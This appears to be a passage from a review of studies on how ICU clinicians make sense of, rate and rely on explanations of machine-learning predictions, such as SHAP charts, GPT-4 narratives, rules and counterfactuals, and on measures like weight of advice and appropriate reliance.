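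Think-aloud transcripts have gaps, because an experienced clinician may recognise a pattern without putting it into words. Talking may also change how clinicians reason. Weick sums up sensemaking in the question "how can I know what I think until I see what I say?" If he is right, people form an account partly by describing it, and clinicians who think aloud may examine their first impressions more than they would in silence. Researchers can test for this effect by having some clinicians work silently and comparing the two groups' decisions.

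Retelling interferes less because it comes afterwards. The researcher hides the screen and asks the clinician to describe what is wrong with the patient and why the model predicted a 46% risk. The useful details are which factors the clinician singled out, how they connected them, and what they added. In the explanation for the invented patient, an oxygen saturation of 91% slightly lowered the predicted risk. A clinician who recalls that it raised the risk has replaced the model's reason with one that makes more medical sense. Researchers learn less from omissions, since the clinician may have forgotten a factor.

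A clinician can understand the patient but misunderstand the model. To test understanding of the model, researchers can change the case and ask what the model would now predict. Replacing the invented patient's high lactate with an average value makes a poor question, because most clinicians would expect the predicted risk to fall even without seeing an explanation. Replacing the oxygen saturation of 91% with the average value makes a better one. If the model is linear in log-odds, this change would remove a share of −0.10 and raise the predicted risk from 46% to 49%, but a clinician who assumes that 91% had raised the risk will expect it to fall. Researchers should ask clinicians who saw no explanation the same questions, to find out how many answer correctly from medical knowledge or by guessing.

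Another method is to hide some of the results behind buttons and record which ones the clinician opens, and in what order. A clinician who opens everything may be thorough or may not know what to look for, so the reason for opening each result is more useful than the number opened.

Researchers can also introduce a new finding partway through a case and see whether the clinician revises their account. Revision is good only when the finding justifies it, so the study needs some findings that should change the account and some that should not. Suppose one group of clinicians revises after 70% of the important findings and 20% of the unimportant ones, and another revises after 70% and 65%. The second group is easily swayed, but a study that used only important findings would score the groups equally. Researchers can also ask clinicians to rank the patient's features before and after seeing an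 explanation, which can show whether they changed their minds but not their reasoning.

### Coding two doctors' accounts of the invented patient

In this invented example, two doctors think aloud about the same 78-year-old patient, and both see the same prediction and list of factors. The researcher later tells both that an ultrasound shows the patient's heart is pumping weakly.

| Stage | Doctor A | Code | Doctor B | Code |
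|---|---|---|---|---|
| First impression | "This is septic shock." | First account | "This is septic shock." | First account |
| Lactate, urine output and norepinephrine | "It all fits." | Adds supporting data | "It fits, but so would a failing heart." | Names a rival account |
| Oxygen saturation | "The model's got that backwards. Never mind." | Explains away a misfit | "Why would 91% lower the risk? How much oxygen are they on?" | Questions a misfit |
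| Next request | "Repeat the lactate. It'll still be high." | Seeks support | "I'd scan the heart. If it's pumping well, I'll stick with sepsis." | Seeks a test |
| Ultrasound result | "Sepsis can do that too." | Keeps the account | "Then the heart may be the main problem." | Revises the account |

Doctor A confirms the first impression. Another high lactate reading would not help Doctor A distinguish septic shock from heart failure, because lactate can be high in both. Doctor B tests the impression by asking for a scan that could count against sepsis, and states in advance what result would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

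Coders need to know why a doctor made a request. If Doctor A had said that a lactate of 2 would make a 46% risk too high, the repeat measurement would have tested the prediction, though still not the diagnosis. An interviewer can ask what result would change the doctor's mind, but this question may prompt a test the doctor would not otherwise have considered, so it is safer to ask it at the end of the case.

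The codes don't show which doctor is right. Sepsis can weaken the heart, so Doctor A's reply to the ultrasound is medically reasonable, and Doctor A may have recognised a familiar pattern. Real transcripts would be more mixed than these, but over many cases researchers could compare the share of testing statements with and without an explanation. If clinicians who saw an explanation added more supporting data and made fewer testing statements, the explanation would be leading them to stop too soon, even if they found it helpful.

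### Clinicians thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) recorded 24 ICU clinicians as they used a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. The clinicians did not have to judge a predicted risk of death. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior doctors in an American ICU), six were advanced practice providers, and three were fellows in training. All worked for one academic hospital system.

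The model recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure, such as norepinephrine) to give over the next four hours. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it selects the dose combination, out of 25, that it estimates will reduce deaths the most.

Each clinician made decisions about four real patients from an ICU database. They had no help from the model with the first patient. For the second, they saw the model's recommendation as text. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each. The researchers picked cases in which the model disagreed with the most common treatment.

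Clinicians rated the model 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw text alone, and they rated how much it had raised their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their decisions matched the model's recommendation about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. With 24 decisions per display, that is a difference of about two decisions. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the ratings may have risen partly because clinicians were getting used to the model.

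Two researchers coded the 12.6 hours of recordings with 23 codes and discussed their disagreements. Sivaraman and colleagues then sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions made with the model | Decisions the model did not influence | What the clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | Kept to their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | Often accepted, changed or postponed parts of the advice |
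| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | Accepted the advice completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The coding shows why agreement with a model is a poor measure of its influence. About 30 of the 72 decisions made with the model matched its advice, but the coders found only 12 in which a clinician had changed the whole decision to follow it. In many of the other matches, the clinician had probably reached the same conclusion independently.

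Counting matches also misses partial influence. One clinician in the Negotiate group planned to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then rechecked the record, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A form that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would miss how each clinician modified the recommendation.

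The four patterns describe how far clinicians relied on the model, not how well they made sense of the case. Under the Ignore pattern, Sivaraman and colleagues quote a doctor who gave fluids as planned but said the recommendation had made them think harder about vasopressors. A doctor in the Trust group accepted the higher-scoring treatment because the data looked good. The first doctor seems to have questioned their own view more, although the model affected their actions less. A study of sensemaking would need to code clinicians' reliance on the model separately from their testing of their own views.

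The explanations limited how far clinicians could pursue their questions. The SHAP chart showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should receive a particular treatment. One clinician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. The chart did not show why, and the clinician rejected the advice. Another had assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. This clinician found blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and spent extra effort guessing where the advice had come from.

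Eleven clinicians said unprompted that they would like to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. The answer form only let them start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged, so only the recordings captured their wish to test their accounts before acting.

### Hoffman's satisfaction scale and scorecard

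*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a user's satisfaction with an explanation from the user's mental model, their internal account of how the system works. Its satisfaction scale measures how well people feel they understand, so a clinician could give an explanation the highest rating and still fail to predict what the model would do with a changed case. The paper provides rating scales that researchers can use as they are, but for mental models it offers a choice of methods, each with strengths and weaknesses.

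Hoffman's group also developed a scorecard that ranks explanations by how much they support sensemaking. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) describes seven levels, plus a null level for systems that explain nothing. The right-hand column applies them to mortality prediction.

| Level | What the explanation offers | Example for a mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the model looked at | A ranked list of measurements |
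| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Earlier patients with accurate predictions |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Earlier patients with misleading predictions |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | The rules that combine lactate with other measurements |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it went wrong | A warning that sedation lowers the coma score |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change the case and see the result | A slider for lactate |
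| 7. Interactive adaptation | Feedback that improves the model or its explanations, and the user's understanding | A clinician's correction that leads to a better explanation |

The scorecard grades what the system offers, not what the user learns from it, so none of its levels measures understanding. Levels 1 and 2 may increase trust or confidence whether or not it is warranted. From Level 3 upwards, users get information that could show them their idea of the model is wrong. At Level 6, they can predict the effect of a change and then check their prediction. If researchers record these predictions, they have evidence of clinicians' understanding that the level alone does not provide.

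Most mortality explanations that researchers have shown clinicians are feature lists, which are Level 1. Levels 2, 3 and 5 are harder to provide for mortality than for tasks such as recognising objects in images, because one patient's outcome doesn't show whether the prediction was right. A developer could instead show groups of patients for whom the model's predictions were too high or too low.

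A higher level is not always better for an ICU. Changing the lactate value in the model helps a clinician learn how the model behaves, but the Zurich researchers warned that the clinician may mistake the new prediction for the effect of treatment. Exploration also takes time. The order of the levels comes from cognitive theory, so researchers still need to test whether clinicians understand a mortality model better as they move up the scale.

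### Can a single rating measure sensemaking?

Some studies reduce sensemaking to one number. In the NEURON study, that number came from a language-model judge, so it could reflect only the text of the explanation. A clinician's rating comes from someone who has tried to make sense of the case, but it records their final impression, not the steps that led to it. Two doctors could both agree that an explanation helped them understand what was happening, even if only one of them had tested the diagnosis.

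A rating may even fall when sensemaking improves. According to Weick, people stop looking once they have a plausible story, so a clinician who stops early may feel surer than one who keeps looking and finds a contradiction. Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no help from the model. The researchers suggest that the chart made clinicians consider more factors. Confusion or the fixed order of the displays could also have raised the ratings, and these causes can't be distinguished from a difficulty rating alone.

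Ratings are still useful, partly because the alternatives take much longer. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded about half an hour per clinician. At that rate, a study with two arms of 48 clinicians each would produce about 50 hours of recordings, and two people would have to code all of them. A rating takes seconds, so researchers can use it to compare many versions of an explanation and drop those that clinicians find confusing. A low score is easier to act on than a high one, because an explanation that confuses most clinicians probably needs rewriting whatever the reason. The feeling of having understood is also worth measuring in itself, since it may determine when a clinician stops looking for other causes.

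More specific questions would make the ratings more useful. "The explanation made me consider another cause" and "I looked for evidence against my first impression" describe sensemaking more directly than "The explanation helped me make sense of the case". Clinicians may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds more careful, so researchers should check the ratings against behaviour. They could record some clinicians thinking aloud and see whether those who give higher ratings also run more tests, notice more planted faults and predict the model's output more accurately. If the ratings are related to none of these, the researchers should report them as a measure of satisfaction.

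## Asking clinicians whether explanations are useful

Researchers often add explanations to intensive care models without finding out what clinicians would do with them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found explanations in 64 studies of ICU sepsis, but few of those studies showed how an explanation would change a clinician's behaviour. Asking clinicians for their opinion is a modest first step. Some researchers ask which explanation clinicians prefer. Others ask whether an explanation increased their trust, helped them understand the model or would save them time, and a clinician can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

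### Four explanations of ICU mortality predictions

Hou and Wang asked 32 American clinicians to compare four explanations of a model that uses ICU admission notes to predict death in hospital. They recruited the clinicians through the freelancing website Upwork. Twenty-five were nurses and three were doctors. Participants needed more than two years of clinical experience or at least two years of medical school, but did not need ICU experience.

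Each participant saw one example of each of the four types of explanation, in random order, and rated how understandable, reasonable and useful it was. They then ranked the types and commented on them.

| Explanation | First choice of | What participants liked | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative from GPT-4 | 15 | 16 found it intuitive and 15 found it accurate | Jargon, and some weak reasons |
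| Words coloured by LIME | 12 | 14 thought the words matched their own thinking | Irrelevant or repeated words |
| Three similar patients | 5 at most | 7 thought it would help with clinical tasks | 14 wanted better explanations, such as closer matches |
| Words highlighted by attention | 0 | 9 liked the simple, single colour | 21 found the highlights irrelevant |

The lead of narratives over LIME is too small to rely on. If the two were equally popular, 27 people would split 15 to 12 or more unevenly about 70% of the time. The evidence that these clinicians disliked the attention highlights is much stronger. Narratives had a wider lead over LIME on confidence, with 18 participants thinking that narratives enhanced it and 12 thinking that LIME did.

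Clinicians were less convinced that the explanations increased their trust. More of them agreed that narratives and similar patients did so than agreed that either kind of highlighting did. Hou and Wang suggest that earlier cases feel like evidence because clinicians also reason from past patients, and they propose adding similar patients to narratives. This combination might persuade clinicians more than it should, because their software retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction.

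Hou and Wang counted a comment under "explanation is accurate" if the participant thought the explanation fitted clinicians' expectations and thought processes. The 15 participants who found the narratives accurate were therefore judging whether they were plausible, not checking them against the mortality model.

### How GPT-4 produced the favourite explanation

GPT-4 wrote its narratives from only the admission note and the predicted outcome, so they could not describe the mortality model's reasoning. If the model had predicted survival because of a quirk in how the hospital formatted its notes, GPT-4 would still have looked through the note for medical reasons to expect survival, and a clinician would probably have found them sensible.

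The clinicians least liked the attention highlights, which came most directly from the mortality model. Their favourite explanation was connected to the model only through the predicted outcome. Attention weights are a poor guide to what drives a prediction, so the clinicians may have been right to dislike them, but a developer cannot use their preferences to determine which explanation is faithful to the model.

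Hou and Wang also reviewed the explanations beforehand to make sure they contained no obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This makes sense in a study of formats, but clinicians who used such a system at work would encounter its mistakes too. The screening may have helped the narratives most, because a language model can invent a symptom in a fluent sentence. Hou and Wang leave it to future work to test whether clinicians would notice invented symptoms.

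The model's predictions were not very good. It classified 87.9% of test patients correctly, while a program that predicted survival for everyone would have been correct for 89.6%. The model was still more useful than that program, since it identified some of the patients who died. Clinicians rated the explanations highly, even though few hospitals would want to use the model.

Participants mostly suggested changes to the narratives' content. They asked for percentages or levels of confidence, references to clinical protocols, and more attention to details such as high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. One participant thought the reasoning about a medication allergy was weak. Developers could make all these changes without making the narratives reflect more accurately how the mortality model reaches its predictions.

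The popularity of narratives fits Zhu and colleagues' argument that a ranked list of variables, even a faithful one, does not by itself give clinicians an account of the illness. They say clinicians use such an account to check a prediction, decide whom to treat first and communicate with others. Some of Hou and Wang's participants wanted narratives to help them communicate, for example to explain a prognosis to patients. A family would then hear GPT-4's reasons as if they were the reasons for the prediction.

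### Three explanations of deterioration on the ward

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) studied a related prediction outside the ICU. Their model estimates whether a patient on a general ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it. The survey took 48 minutes on average, so people with little patience for explanations may have dropped out.

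For each of five patients, participants learned that the model had predicted a high risk and looked at a table of the patient's measurements. They then saw three explanations in random order. The attribution explanation showed how much each measurement at each time had contributed to the predicted risk. The counterfactual replaced some of the patient's measurements with other patients' values until the predicted risk fell below the 95th percentile. The rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20, that would probably keep the predicted risk above that threshold whatever else changed.

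Participants rated their agreement with three statements about each explanation, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
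| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

A score of 0.54 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". It measures whether participants thought their trust had risen, not how much they trusted the model. Attribution's lead was statistically significant on all three statements. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, attribution still scored highest, but none of the differences was significant.

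The displays may have favoured attribution. Each attribution explanation showed the five features with the largest contributions, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it included every feature from the competing explanations. It also charted the patient's measurements over time, while the rule was only text. A fairer comparison would give each explanation the same features and charts.

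The choice of patients also made it easy for explanations to increase trust. Brown and colleagues started with five patients at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, then altered some measurements to push the risk higher. A clinician on the research team confirmed that all five seemed realistic and high-risk. Participants never saw a false alarm or a patient the model had wrongly rated as low-risk, so the explanations only had to support a conclusion that most clinicians would have reached anyway. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

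Participants' written comments were harsher than their ratings. Fifteen of the 23 comments about counterfactuals were negative and four were positive, although the average ratings for counterfactuals were all above zero. For attribution, 15 of 24 comments were positive. People with complaints may be more likely to comment, but clinicians may also tick "agree somewhat" for an explanation they would not choose to use.

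### The count of rank changes

Brown and colleagues also measured whether explanations changed which features clinicians considered important. Before seeing any explanation, participants ranked the five features that most strongly indicated a high risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. Each feature whose rank differed from the previous ranking counted as one rank change.

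Suppose a doctor ranks the invented 78-year-old's factors in this order: lactate, urine output, norepinephrine, age, oxygen saturation. The explanation gives age a larger share than norepinephrine, so the doctor swaps them, and the count is 2. If the doctor instead moves age to the top, the three factors above it each drop one place and the count is 4, even though the doctor changed their mind about only one factor.

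The average count was 0.81 for attribution, 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals. Attribution's lead over both was statistically significant after adjustment for the order of the explanations and differences between participants and cases. The counts were small overall, averaging 0.68 across all three types. If every revision were a simple swap, about one explanation in three would have led to a revision. The survey filled in the previous ranking automatically, so participants who were short of time could leave it as it was.

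This measure improves on asking people whether an explanation influenced them, because it records something they did. But nobody was asked to revise a ranking without seeing an explanation, so some of the changes may have come from looking at the patient's data again. The count also doesn't show whether a change improved the ranking or even moved it towards the explanation. And a doctor who moves age above norepinephrine in the ranking may still treat the patient the same way.

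### Clinicians preferred the display they understood least

The same SHAP shares can be more or less useful depending on how developers display them. In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays for a model that predicts whether an ICU patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. A force plot showed which measurements raised or lowered the predicted risk. A bar chart showed how important each measurement was over time. A heat map put the patient's measurements and their SHAP shares in one grid.

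| Display | Preferred by about | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

The heat map also had the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, although clinicians made the most mistakes with it. They may have liked having everything in one place and expected to get better at reading it. Or the heat map may have made them feel they understood more than they did. The survey measured a first encounter, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Testing the same clinicians again after a few weeks of practice would help.

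Clinicians elsewhere have been less keen on heat maps. A senior doctor in the Zurich study of delayed cerebral ischaemia objected to one. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Dresden of a heat map inspired by that design. The planned system would recommend settings for a ventilator, the machine that helps an ICU patient breathe. Four resident physicians thought the heat map might suit research but not daily work, and four ICU nurses thought nursing staff would not be interested in it. Both groups preferred a bar chart of the seven most important measurements.

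### Explanations for ventilator settings

Jung and colleagues designed an interface with two screens. The main screen showed the recommended settings, the system's certainty, and a warning if any input was highly unusual. The second showed which measurements had been available, how important each one was, and a simple rule that approximated how the system had reached its recommendation. The clinicians discussed mock-ups without real patient data or written cases.

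Physicians and nurses both liked the main screen. On the second screen, physicians chose the most detailed list of available measurements, which included values and times. Nurses chose the shortest list and still complained of too much information.

Whether clinicians found an explanation easy to understand did not predict whether they wanted it at work. Most of the nurses found the chart of important measurements understandable and well presented, but they tended to disagree that it suited clinical work. Three of the four physicians agreed that the rule was easy to understand, but none rated it suitable for clinical practice. They worried that such a simple rule would make users think they understood a complicated model, and that inexperienced staff would learn rules that nobody had validated. The physicians objected so strongly that Jung and colleagues did not show the rule to the nurses.

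These physicians seem to have rejected the rule because it was too easy to believe. Researchers who surveyed them only about clarity would have recommended it. The physicians' worry also applies to narratives, since a short, fluent paragraph can make a mortality model seem simpler than it is.

The evidence comes from only eight people, and the physicians and nurses differed in experience as well as profession. The physicians belonged to a research group involved in the project and had seen earlier designs, while the nurses were new to it and had little or no experience with AI decision support. Someone who has helped to develop a system may be more willing to read its details.

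### When the model's features lowered trust

Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* that showing clinicians the information a model uses can reduce their trust in it. They tested 47 critical care physicians from five Israeli hospitals with a simulated system that predicts bacteraemia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. Each physician read three cases, saw the system's prediction for each and stated whether they agreed with it.

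All the physicians saw charts of ten measurements over time. Beside the charts, one group saw a table of the ten features that most affected the algorithm's predictions, many of which clinicians do not normally use for this purpose. The other two groups saw the measurements that clinicians usually check, with their normal ranges. One of these groups also had to type in the patient's values before exploring the rest of the screen.

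Physicians who saw the algorithm's features reported lower trust on a questionnaire afterwards, though the result was borderline (P = 0.05). They rated the system as less technically competent. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the features may have confused the physicians, but ratings of how understandable the system was did not differ significantly between the displays. The physicians may instead have doubted the system because it relied on measurements they would not have chosen.

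The study could not isolate the effect of adding an explanation, because the algorithm's features replaced the familiar measurements and normal ranges. Physicians may have disliked losing the information they wanted. The table also listed the values of important features without showing how much each one had contributed to the prediction. The statistical analysis adjusted for how relevant each physician rated the information, but the displays were supposed to differ in relevance, so it is hard to tell how large the effect of the display was.

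Despite their lower trust, the physicians agreed with the system about as often whichever display they saw. With 15 or 16 people per group and three cases per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Every prediction was also accurate, so a physician who trusted the system less had no errors to catch.

Brown and colleagues' participants, by contrast, thought that seeing the model's features increased their trust. Brown and colleagues asked people to judge how an explanation had affected them after they had seen the patient's data, while Katzburg and colleagues compared the trust of separate groups, none of which knew about the other displays. A clinician can sincerely report that an explanation increased their trust even if they would have trusted the model just as much without it.

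### Preferences by form of explanation

Clinicians haven't preferred the same form of explanation in every study, partly because researchers have rarely compared the same ones. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), most critical care studies have used SHAP. Hou and Wang's survey didn't include a SHAP chart and Brown and colleagues' study didn't include a narrative, so we can't tell from these studies whether clinicians would prefer a narrative to a good chart of feature attributions for an ICU mortality prediction.

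The method used to produce an explanation is a poor predictor of how clinicians will judge it. LIME came second in Hou and Wang's survey, where it appeared as coloured words in a note. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians reviewed three patients and criticised LIME as, among other things, too abstract for clinical decisions without more training. They praised a SHAP plot for showing immediately what mattered most, but that plot summarised the model's behaviour across many patients, so it could not show why any one patient was at risk.

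Rules did badly in both studies that tested them in hospital medicine or intensive care. Brown and colleagues' participants gave rules the lowest trust scores, and the Dresden physicians wanted to leave them out. Most comments about counterfactuals in Brown and colleagues' study were negative, but 15 of the 18 participants who wanted to see several types of explanation together included counterfactuals, the same number as included attribution.

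A counterfactual that clinicians like could also be dangerous. One example from the cardiology pilot is that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%. Clinicians may like this statement because it sounds like treatment advice, but it describes only how the model's output would change.

Most clinicians in two of the studies wanted short attributions. Thirty of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants preferred to see only the top few features, and both groups in Dresden chose the seven-item chart. Hou and Wang's participants, however, tended to want more highlighted words, more similar patients and more reasons. An admission note contains many more details than a chart of vital signs, so three reasons may leave out more of what clinicians consider relevant.

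### Nurses, physicians and time pressure

The preference for narratives in ICU mortality prediction comes mostly from nurses. Hou and Wang's survey included only three doctors, so it provides almost no evidence about what intensive care physicians would choose.

Brown and colleagues had a more even mix, with 21 nurses and 17 physicians. On the scale from −2 to +2, physicians rated the importance of explanations at 1.50 on average before seeing the cases and 1.89 afterwards. Nurses' average was 1.0 both times. The researchers suggest that nurses follow protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do. This is consistent with the role differences in the Pittsburgh focus groups, but Brown and colleagues did not test it. They found no significant difference between the professions in how much explanations raised trust, improved understanding or changed rankings. Nurses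 may therefore respond to an explanation much as physicians do but consider it less necessary.

The Dresden nurses' wishes seem to conflict with those of the nurses who liked narratives, perhaps because the settings differed. Hou and Wang's participants read admission notes in an online survey, while the Dresden nurses were judging a tablet that would stand beside a patient's ventilator. Nurses may welcome a paragraph during a handover but find it a nuisance while an alarm is sounding.

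None of these studies put clinicians under time pressure. Katzburg and colleagues set no time limit, and Brown and colleagues' participants took most of an hour over five cases. Hou and Wang asked participants how much time their favourite explanation would save. Ten of the 15 who chose narratives and nine of the 12 who chose LIME expected considerable or significant savings, but they were guessing about a method they already liked and had not used at work.

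One participant in that survey said, "Highlight saves time and we need that," but thought that narratives gave more in-depth reasoning if there was time to read them. Hou and Wang accordingly recommend quick explanations for urgent care and longer ones for less acute phases. Jung and colleagues' two-level interface offers both, but the nurses doubted that they would open the second screen. Some staff would probably never see an important warning placed there.

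Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by giving clinicians 20 seconds to read an explanation, then asking what they would check next. They could repeat the test without a time limit, using explanations for other patients. Clinicians who rate a narrative highly when they have time to read it might find a short list of measurements more useful when they have to hurry.

### What a favourable rating supports

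A favourable rating is good evidence that clinicians would be willing to read an explanation, at least in the conditions of the survey. That matters because an explanation can't help anyone who ignores it. Ratings and comments can also reveal faults in a display without a clinical trial. Hou and Wang learned from this kind of feedback that highlighting "of" and "with" annoys people.

General questions about explanations are less informative. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which did not concern ICU mortality, more than 87% of participants thought it important to know how much each feature had contributed. Wanting to know the model's uncertainty drew the most strong agreement, but the difference between it and feature contributions was not statistically significant. It is easy to agree that information is important, and clinicians might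 answer differently if they had to remove something else from the screen to make room for it.

Clinicians' attitude to the tool can also affect how they rate its explanations. Van der Meijden (2023) reports that ICU physicians had a favourable view of a tool that predicts readmission or death within seven days of leaving the unit. A physician who already wants such a tool may rate its explanation highly, whatever the explanation contains. In Brown and colleagues' study, participants who trusted machine-learning models more at the start also reported that the explanations were easier to understand.

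Clinicians may rate an explanation favourably even if it is unfaithful to the model, they have misunderstood it or it does not improve their decisions. When Sivaraman and colleagues added a SHAP chart to advice on sepsis treatment, clinicians rated the model as more useful, but their decisions did not match its recommendations more often. Researchers therefore also need to record how much clinicians change their initial judgements.

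Hou and Wang's method suggests a simple way to test what a high rating for a narrative means. Researchers could give GPT-4 the same admission note twice, once with a prediction of death and once with a prediction of survival, and show each narrative to a different group of clinicians. If both groups found their narrative accurate and reassuring, the ratings would reflect GPT-4's ability to write a convincing case for either prediction. If clinicians rated the narrative for the wrong outcome much lower, a high rating would be better evidence that the prediction fitted the patient.

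## Measuring whether explanations change decisions

A doctor can find an explanation useful and still make the decision they would have made without it. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers record the doctor's estimate or decision before and after showing it, or compare doctors who saw it with doctors who did not. It is harder to determine whether a change was an improvement.

### Weight of advice

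Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that their final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks the invented 78-year-old has a 30% risk of dying in hospital, sees the model's prediction of 46% and settles on 38%. The weight of advice is (38 − 30) / (46 − 30) = 0.5. A doctor who stays at 30% scores 0, and one who adopts 46% scores 1. Scores can fall outside this range. A doctor who reacts against the model and drops to 25% scores −0.31.

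The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is unreliable when the two are close. If the advice is 46%, a doctor who moves from 45% to 50% has moved only five points but scores 5. Researchers usually leave such cases out, which excludes those in which the model confirmed the doctor's view, although an explanation might have made the doctor more confident. Some also replace scores above 1 with 1 and negative scores with 0, which hides the doctors who moved away from the advice.

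An average score of 0.5 can mean that every doctor moved halfway from their first estimate to the model's prediction, or that half the doctors ignored the prediction and half copied it. The score also depends on the scale. A doctor who moves from 1% to 5.5% when the model predicts 10% scores 0.5 in percentage points but 0.73 in log-odds. Some doctors would revise their estimate after a second look at the chart even without advice, so a study needs a group that makes both estimates unaided.

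Weight of advice only works for numerical answers. For choices such as whether to order a scan, researchers can use the switch fraction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes this as how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice.

### Why acceptance alone cannot measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Weight of advice alone can't show whether reliance was appropriate, because a high value is good only if the advice is right.

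In this invented example, two doctors each see 100 patients and diagnose each patient with either sepsis or heart failure, first alone and then with a model's advice.

| First diagnosis | Model's advice | Patients | Doctor C ends up agreeing with the model | Doctor D ends up agreeing with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
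| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Total | 100 | 88 | 88 |

Doctors C and D both agree with the model 88% of the time, but Doctor C's final diagnosis is right for 84 patients and Doctor D's for 72. In 70 of the 88 agreements, the doctor had already reached the same diagnosis alone, so the model did not change it.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision-making, describes a measure that counts only the cases in which the person and the model disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer. Doctor C scores 80% and Doctor D 50%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Doctor C scores 80% and Doctor D 20%. In the experiment that introduced the measure, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.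 An explanation could therefore change how often people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Explanations or other changes to the system improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so the results may not apply to intensive care doctors, who often have good reasons for rejecting advice.

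### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur et al., 2025) found that clinicians followed advice more closely when it came with a clinical interpretation. The task was not mortality prediction, and the participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the system's advice, which gave the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The researchers used six cases for each form of advice and varied the order.

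| Average score | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.32 | 68.53 | 72.74 |

The first three rows combine the study's averages for faculty, fellows and residents, assuming group sizes of 11, 9 and 43. These sizes reproduce the overall usability scores.

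The increase in weight of advice varied between departments. Among emergency doctors, it rose from 0.43 when they saw only the result to 0.83 when they saw the full explanation. Among surgical doctors, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not a statistically significant increase, although their satisfaction scores rose from about 18 to 31. Anyone relying on those scores alone would have inferred a large effect on decisions that may not exist. However, the study included only about 20 surgical doctors, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

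The clinical interpretation may have worked because it explained the model better, or because it gave clinicians medical information they would have found persuasive from any source. For the invented patient, a note that high lactate, low urine output and norepinephrine together suggest shock could raise a doctor's estimate even if no model had made a prediction. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities using the three conditions, because the interpretation always appeared with both the result and SHAP. They could test them by showing one group the same clinical note without any prediction, and another group the prediction with the note but without SHAP.

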